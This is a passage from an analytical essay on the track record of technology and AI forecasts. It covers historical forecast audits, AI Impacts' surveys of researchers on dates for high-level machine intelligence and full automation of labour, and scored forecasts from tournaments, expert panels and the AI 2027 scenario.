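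Accuracy also varied by subject. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than others in Fye and colleagues' sample.

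Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds that projecting past progress forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated later progress in materials, transport and drugs, and that only electronics beat the projection. He also mentions that automated grocery stores were technically feasible by 1998 but people didn't want them, so a forecaster could have been right about the technology and still wrong about its use.

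These results are mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, but predicting that businesses will use many computers is much easier than predicting when a computer will do a general task. Among the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* takes from these collections, the closest to a prediction of human-level AI is a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which can't be graded without deciding whether a chess program has a high IQ.

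### Why the audits disagree

The success rates of 14% and 76% come from very different scoring rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong, because they would allow only about seven years on either side of 2020. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, forecasters never lose marks for expecting something too late. Kott and Perconti also didn't require any army to adopt the weapon, reasoning that armies often wait for a war before buying one.

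Partial credit explains little of the difference. If only forecasts that scored above one half count as successes, 59 of the 81 succeeded, still 73%. The choice of forecasts probably matters more. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements. Some of their forecasters may also have been describing projects that had already begun, since a major American weapon takes around twenty years to develop. However, Kott and Perconti also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", which would tend to lower the score.

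An auditor's choice of documents can change the success rate even when the scoring rule stays the same. Fye and colleagues found that 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Mullins applied the same test to technology forecasts at least ten years ahead and found that 37% did. One likely reason for the higher rate is that her client, the Open Philanthropy Project, had picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour. They included *The Year 2000*, which had 32 forecasts that Mullins could check. She counted 12 (37.5%) as successes, which is close enough to Albright's 45% that the difference could be chance.

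The two studies also differ on how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that it fell sharply beyond ten years. Mullins found no decline after that point. In that study, 34% of forecasts succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Both could be right if most of the loss in accuracy happens in the first decade. The rule for counting a forecast as correct may also hide some of the decline, because it allows a thirty-year forecast nine years' leeway on either side and a ten-year forecast only three.

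Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, against 16% of those from experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the low figure may reflect that study rather than experts in general. Some of the study's forecasts were odd, such as the one that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, even though they had had the bazooka since 1942.

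Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this does not rule out a bias towards optimism. Mullins measures error as the gap between the predicted and actual dates, so it can't be calculated for events that still haven't happened. A forecast of human hibernation by 2000, for example, was plainly too early but would not count as an early one.

Accuracy scores may also depend on who does the grading. Hines, a futurist, reports that he, his colleagues and a fellow futurist were about 67% accurate, and that Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions. Luu, an outsider, scored the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions at 3% and found John Naisbitt's too vague to score. Because these scores cover different people's forecasts, the gap doesn't prove that forecasters grade themselves leniently, but it is a good reason to check who graded the predictions.

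### What gets into the record

Many of the recorded forecasts that audits rely on were vague. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella and someone planning a rocket launch could reasonably disagree about whether it came true. Albright's judges disagreed most about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple rule or contemporary poll to compare their forecasts with. Open Philanthropy looked for a large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided these problems and found none.

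The audits also don't count technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor gadgets but missed the internet would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as false predictions, since an army can lose to a weapon it never expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but cites mobile phones and computers as exceptions that surprised even some of their promoters.

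Selective memory makes informal records of predictions even less reliable. *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) argues that people remember inventions that worked and forget hopes that came to nothing, such as cancer researchers' belief in the early 1970s that they would defeat the disease within five years. With AI, people seem to do the reverse, quoting Simon's failed forecast much more often than the cautious answers of 1972. Either habit lets someone choose cases to suit a conclusion.

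A systematic collection can also be lopsided. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 entries in a cleaned-up version of the AI predictions and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had close ties to the futurists. A search by people from another part of the field might have found quite different dates.

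Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century, and a publisher has more reason to want that book. People compiling predictions can add to the bias by recording "AI will arrive by 2029" as a prediction and ignoring "AI will not arrive by 2029". The original collection included only Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

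Surveys should be less affected by this, because people usually agree to take part before they see the question, and their answers are usually anonymous. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same dates. It estimates the overall effect at less than a decade. But surveys of AI researchers have another bias, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts guesses that this alone could make the median date around two decades too early.

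## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them when AI will reach dozens of milestones, from folding laundry to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It has kept the questions almost identical, so readers can see how researchers' expectations have changed. It also words some questions in more than one way, which shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

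### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Of these, 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the next two rounds. In 2022, the team invited a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences. In 2023, it added four more venues and paid participants $50, after a small trial showed that payment increased the number of replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers.

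The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

The table gives the year in which the averaged forecast reaches 50% for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL).

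| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These samples are large, but they don't cover the field evenly. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was 61% as high among those who replied as among those who did not. The organisers of the 2024 round think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to compile the invitation list. Researchers at these companies are also the most likely to have seen unreleased systems.

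Only 7.6% of 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when something like HLMI would arrive, and the organisers estimated that the whole questionnaire took about 16 minutes. The surveys therefore mostly collect quick estimates from people who know the technology well but don't specialise in forecasting it.

### From three numbers to a date

The team fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three estimates. This curve has only two adjustable numbers, usually too few to make it pass through all three points, so the fit is approximate. If someone writes "never", the team enters 100 million years.

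The date the team gets by averaging the curves may not be close to what most of the researchers expect. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 5%, 45% and 100%. The average is 50%, so the survey's date would be 2045, even though one researcher thinks HLMI is very unlikely by then and another is certain of it.

### Twelve years in fourteen months

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier in about fourteen months, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. (In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) recalculated the 2022 date as 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning, so some accounts give the shift as thirteen years.)

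The most likely explanation for the shift is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and impressed researchers. The wording of the questions had not changed. The larger pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the shift either, because people from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample.

The shift shows that the 2022 respondents' date was fragile. It does not prove that they were careless, since forecasters should change their dates after surprising news. They had put HLMI about 37 years away, and events over little more than a year cut that wait by a third. Thirty-seven years leaves time for many more surprises, some of which could move the date later. The full 2022 curve allowed somewhat for fast progress, since it gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029.

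The HLMI date moved earlier in all three revisions. Forecasters who already use everything they know can't predict which way their next revision will go. If anything, the date should move later as years pass without HLMI, because each one rules out some of the early possibilities. Three revisions in a row would all be earlier one time in eight if both directions were equally likely, so this pattern is weak evidence that the dates from 2016 and 2022 were too late. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round, so its averages don't show how individuals changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to that, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's views on timelines from spring 2026.

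Oddly, though, forecasts for narrower tasks didn't follow the same pattern. Between 2016 and the later rounds, the dates for 15 of 18 comparable tasks moved later while the HLMI date moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date fell by over a decade, the dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers expected most of these tasks in less than ten years, so the dates had less room to fall. Even so, researchers do not seem to have reached the HLMI date by combining their forecasts for particular abilities.

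### Every task, but not every job

The clearest sign of noise is the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. In the 2024 round, researchers predicted that FAOL would arrive 56 years after HLMI, and the gap was even wider in earlier rounds. But a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job that way too. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

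*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined the 2023 answers and found that the average probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while the average probability of FAOL did not reach 20% until 2051. The gap is therefore not due only to a few people who think full automation will take centuries.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024) says the same. One of several explanations they suggest is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But the effect would have to be very large. To bring a 50% chance of HLMI down to a 20% chance of FAOL, respondents would need to think that a disruption big enough to prevent full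 automation was about 60% likely by mid-century (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

The order of the questions may also help explain the gap. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to their own work. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures one very capable machine. If so, the gap exists partly because a simpler picture leads to an earlier date.

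The 2024 preprint adds that respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have estimated when businesses would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

A 2016 result counts against some of these explanations. Respondents who had studied in Europe expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 80 years, those who had studied in Asia in 109 years, and those who had studied in North America in 124 years. Yet the whole sample expected HLMI in only 45 years. AI research involves little physical work and is one job rather than all of them, so neither physical work nor the demanding word "all" can be the whole explanation. Researchers seem to find it harder to imagine a machine replacing a person in a job than a machine doing everything the job involves. In 2023 they also expected HLMI three years before AI would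 solve a famous open mathematics problem, even though HLMI includes that task.

The organisers could learn more by asking half of the respondents about specific jobs before asking them about HLMI. If that half gave HLMI dates decades later than the other half did, the order of the questions would be a large part of the explanation.

The gap also means that writers can choose which date to quote. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date. Readers will therefore mostly see the earlier date. They may also see the wrong definition of HLMI. Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap but describe HLMI as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is the older and easier definition. A gap would be much less surprising if the survey had used that definition.

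### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecast dates also depend on whether respondents are asked to give the year for a given probability or the probability for a given year. A consistent forecaster's answers would lie on the same probability curve either way.

In the 2023 data that Adamczewski published, respondents who were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within a given time gave median answers of only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After the team fitted and averaged the curves, the estimated time to HLMI was 17 years with the first question format and 34 years with the second.

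The reported date of 2047 combines the results of two question formats, one of which gave 2040 and the other 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the change in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The effect has appeared in every round for which the organisers have published details, and in 2016 it affected every prediction question. In one extreme case from 2023, half of those asked for the chance that retail sales would be automatable by 2073 said 90% or less, but more than 85% of those asked when the chance would reach 90% gave a year before 2073. Perhaps people treat the years in the question as a hint about how long such things take. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the psychological literature on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight. That is reasonable when nobody knows which is better, but the average of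 two contradictory answers can still be wrong.

### How the narrow milestones turned out

Many of the narrower milestones should be checkable by now, although nobody can yet check the HLMI dates. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. Their dates included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays and 2027 for driving a truck.

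The translation date looks about right, since language models could translate most widely spoken languages competently by then. The essay date was about three years too late, because ChatGPT could already write a respectable school essay when it came out in November 2022. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and coding agents were doing this kind of work by 2026. These examples suggest that researchers underestimated progress on text and code tasks, but they don't show that the narrow forecasts were too late in general. The later respondents pushed back 15 of 18 task dates, so they evidently thought their predecessors had often been too optimistic.

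The forecasts are hard to score completely because whether a milestone has been met often depends on its exact wording. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a few months before the first survey, but the survey's Go milestone requires a machine to win after training on no more games than the best human players have played. The question includes estimates of 50,000 games played by Lee and 100 million by AlphaGo.

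The Python milestone is harder to judge. It requires concise, readable Python code that implements a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. OpenAI's Codex model could write short Python programs like this in 2021, which suggests that AI had met the milestone before the 2022 survey. But under the question's wording, the system receives "only" a description of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. Codex had learned from a vast collection of public code, which would have included many quicksort programs.

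Whether Codex met the milestone depends on whether "only" refers to the request alone or also to the training data. In 2016, it was natural to imagine a machine working out the method from examples. Developers instead trained models on most of the code they could find, and they have had little reason to remove every sorting program from the data to test whether a model could reinvent one. The forecasters were predicting when machines would gain an ability, but the question also contained an assumption about how.

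Other milestones have similar problems. The school essay must pass "plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied passages. Schools now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing, so an original essay by a machine could pass the first check and fail the second. The survey also counts a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to try, so a milestone can be met without anyone demonstrating it. If no laboratory tries to make a general-purpose robot assemble any LEGO set, it may never be clear whether the survey's date for that was right.

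AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in later rounds of its survey, whether or not its staff thought AI had already mastered them. This makes the rounds easier to compare, but it means some respondents were predicting when AI would master tasks that others would have said it could already do.

### How much the averaging matters

Even with the same answers, different analysts can produce different headline dates. Adamczewski tested several of the choices involved.

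Adamczewski found that replacing the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass through all three points barely changed the averaged forecast, probably because most of the gamma curves fit acceptably. Some fit very badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%.

The method of combining people's curves matters much more. AI Impacts uses the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski uses the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0%, 1%, 2%, 40% and 90%. The mean is about 27% and the median is 2%. For distant years the mean is lower than the median, because a minority who think full automation will never happen pull it down. If more than a fifth of respondents give a chance close to zero, the mean can't reach 80%, whatever the others think.

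Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that they are two versions of one question. The table compares the result with that of the original method.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

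The merged date, 2073, is 26 years later than the usual headline date, though it is based on the same answers. The 2110 date for FAOL is Adamczewski's figure and differs slightly from the published 2116. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. Merging prevents people from quoting whichever date they prefer, but if respondents understood the questions differently, 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

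Adamczewski's more useful change is to show how much researchers disagree. The published charts include a narrow band around the average, which shows how precisely the survey has estimated that average. Some readers may mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. In the merged data, a quarter of researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. On FAOL alone, answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few near the average. He would rather report that researchers think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103 than give any single year.

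### Whether the average can still inform

Grace and her colleagues accept that, with such wide disagreement, many individual answers must be far off. But they argue that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, as it has been in other fields, because some people guess too early and others too late.

Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person. If researchers' HLMI dates typically miss by 40 years in random directions, the average of the 2023 survey's 1,714 answers would miss by only about one year (40/√1,714). But errors that everyone shares do not cancel, however many people reply. In that survey, asking for a year and asking for a probability gave dates 17 years apart, so at least one of the two formats must be pushing the average well away from the right date.

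Different surveys have at least produced similar average dates. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked other groups an almost identical HLMI question. The median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the first AI Impacts survey's result. This shows that the date doesn't depend much on which AI specialists answer, but two surveys that ask the same question can still share an error.

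In 2016, researchers with more citations or longer careers, who were presumably better informed, gave much the same dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as everyone else. Forecasts did differ greatly by where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than the rest. Differences in knowledge about AI seem unlikely to explain the original gap.

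In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace concedes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" but argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the rough guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to ask researchers, and their answers are precise enough for some purposes. A government that assumes HLMI is impossible this century can learn from the surveys that most of the field disagrees. But it cannot use them to decide whether to prepare for 2040 or 2057, because the 2023 survey produced both dates, depending on how researchers were asked.

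## Forecasts that have been scored against outcomes

Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI, but forecasters have answered many questions with deadlines of months or a few years, and enough of these have come due to compare how different groups did. Most groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, though the size of the error varied a lot with the group and the wording of the question.

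### The 2022 tournament

The 2.3% forecast for an olympiad gold medal came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The institute gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether good short-run forecasters held distinctive views about the long run.

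By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcome on four measures of AI progress. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
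| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the two groups had forecast 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes respectively. So these forecasters did not underestimate new technology in general. Kay had found that progress since the 1960s differed in a similar way between electronics and other fields.

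Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on these two climate questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasts were less accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extrapolating the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

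People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

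### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the same institute started a panel that answers new questions about AI roughly every month. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each set of five or six questions, far more per question than respondents to the AI Impacts survey did.

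Many questions require panellists to give three numbers. For a benchmark score, these are the scores they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule penalises each point too high three times as much as each point too low for the 25% number, and does the reverse for the 75% number. Panellists therefore do best, on average, by stating the range they believe.

The panel's early forecasts about benchmarks have mostly been too low. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. In April 2025 the best AI score on it was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

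However, the official result could be lower. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the benchmark's developers corrected errors in 42% of its problems. Under the panel's rules, if the problems change, the institute will try to have AI systems tested on the April 2025 version. If many of the errors were in the official answers, a system that solved every problem correctly would lose marks on that version, and a forecast of 75% might prove fairly accurate.

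Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That matched the forecast for the end of 2030, but a reader of the report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. The median forecast for 2026 meant solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

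The panel's forecasts of time horizons came closer. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. As of 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was below both medians, but the panel had expected AI to take most of a year to get that far.

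Panellists did not change their broader views much after these surprises. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

In the spring survey, experts also gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which the organisers defined as a system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters said 2047. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median expert views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

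### The misreported scenario question

The panel's most widely quoted result was initially reported incorrectly. Murphy and colleagues gave panellists three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it can write a prize-winning novel, run a film studio and fix the plumbing in any home. The moderate scenario lies between them. The first version of the white paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

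But panellists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of the three scenarios as the best match at the end of 2030. A panellist who is certain that progress will be rapid, but expects a third of the panel to disagree, should answer 67% for the rapid scenario, not 100%. The average answer of 23% is therefore a prediction of that scenario's share of the vote, not its probability. Even if it were a probability, it would be the chance that the rapid scenario matches best, not that everything in it comes true. After readers pointed this out, the institute reworded its report.

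### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expected AI to advance quickly predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people whom AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, had recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Around the start of 2025, the respondents predicted where various measures would stand at the end of the year.

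| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
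| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey. Still, the respondents showed little overall bias: they were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

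Respondents did worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave a starting figure that was several months old; the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many reasoned that revenue would double or triple in the year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew nearly fivefold. They underestimated revenue but greatly overestimated public concern about technology.

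People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as those who expected it later. Discouragingly, as in the tournament, accuracy about the next year gave little indication of who was right about the longer run.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than most forecasts. It described AI taking over programming and then rapidly improving itself during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, based on preliminary data. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

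The 65% figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the scenario's $18 billion. The figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories first. They note that averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that method worse.

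One comparison is ambiguous because the group drew its published graph incorrectly. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, which suggests that the forecast was about right. But they were growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which would make the forecast far too optimistic.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had joined the expert panel, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that advances these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

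Todd also graded his own formal forecasts, and judged that three had fallen within his stated range and two had been much too slow. He predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames two mistakes. He didn't know in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark to be followed later by a rise from 10% to 12%, when the same trend would have doubled the score again, from 10% to 20%.

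His admission of error makes the comparison more believable, but he still chose which forecasts to include. That choice matters most for company leaders, who mostly made loose statements in interviews and essays. A chief executive can choose what to predict and how vaguely, whereas panellists had to answer the organisers' questions. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' public predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and much of that period is still to come.

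### Mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics seem to have failed most badly. Several groups predicted when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, before AI systems became capable of research.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The proof shows that it does not, by constructing a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 AI agents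 found the proof after 88 hours, and the system then spent another 17 hours on a version that a computer could check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven, followed in November.

A year or two earlier, hardly anyone had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem so soon. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd, twelve years after the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In summer 2026, weeks or months before the proof, leading forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at 5%, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

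The expert panel's forecasts are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' estimates of the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help people solve one, as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The question requires credible reports of such a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a group of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

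In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, explains that the Clay institute recognises a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted it. He therefore gave just 2% for 2027, a forecast he saw as almost certain to score well. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mostly because the head of Google DeepMind had suggested in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away.

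If Mayland reads the rules correctly, the 2027 question will resolve "no", despite two proofs in 2026. The median expert's 10% would then get a Brier score of 0.01, close to perfect. If the question had simply been whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by then, the same 10% would have scored 0.81. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". If he was answering the panel's question, as seems likely from the date, he will probably score very well.

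| Forecast | What has to happen | After the proofs of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: about 2054 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Happened about 28 years early |
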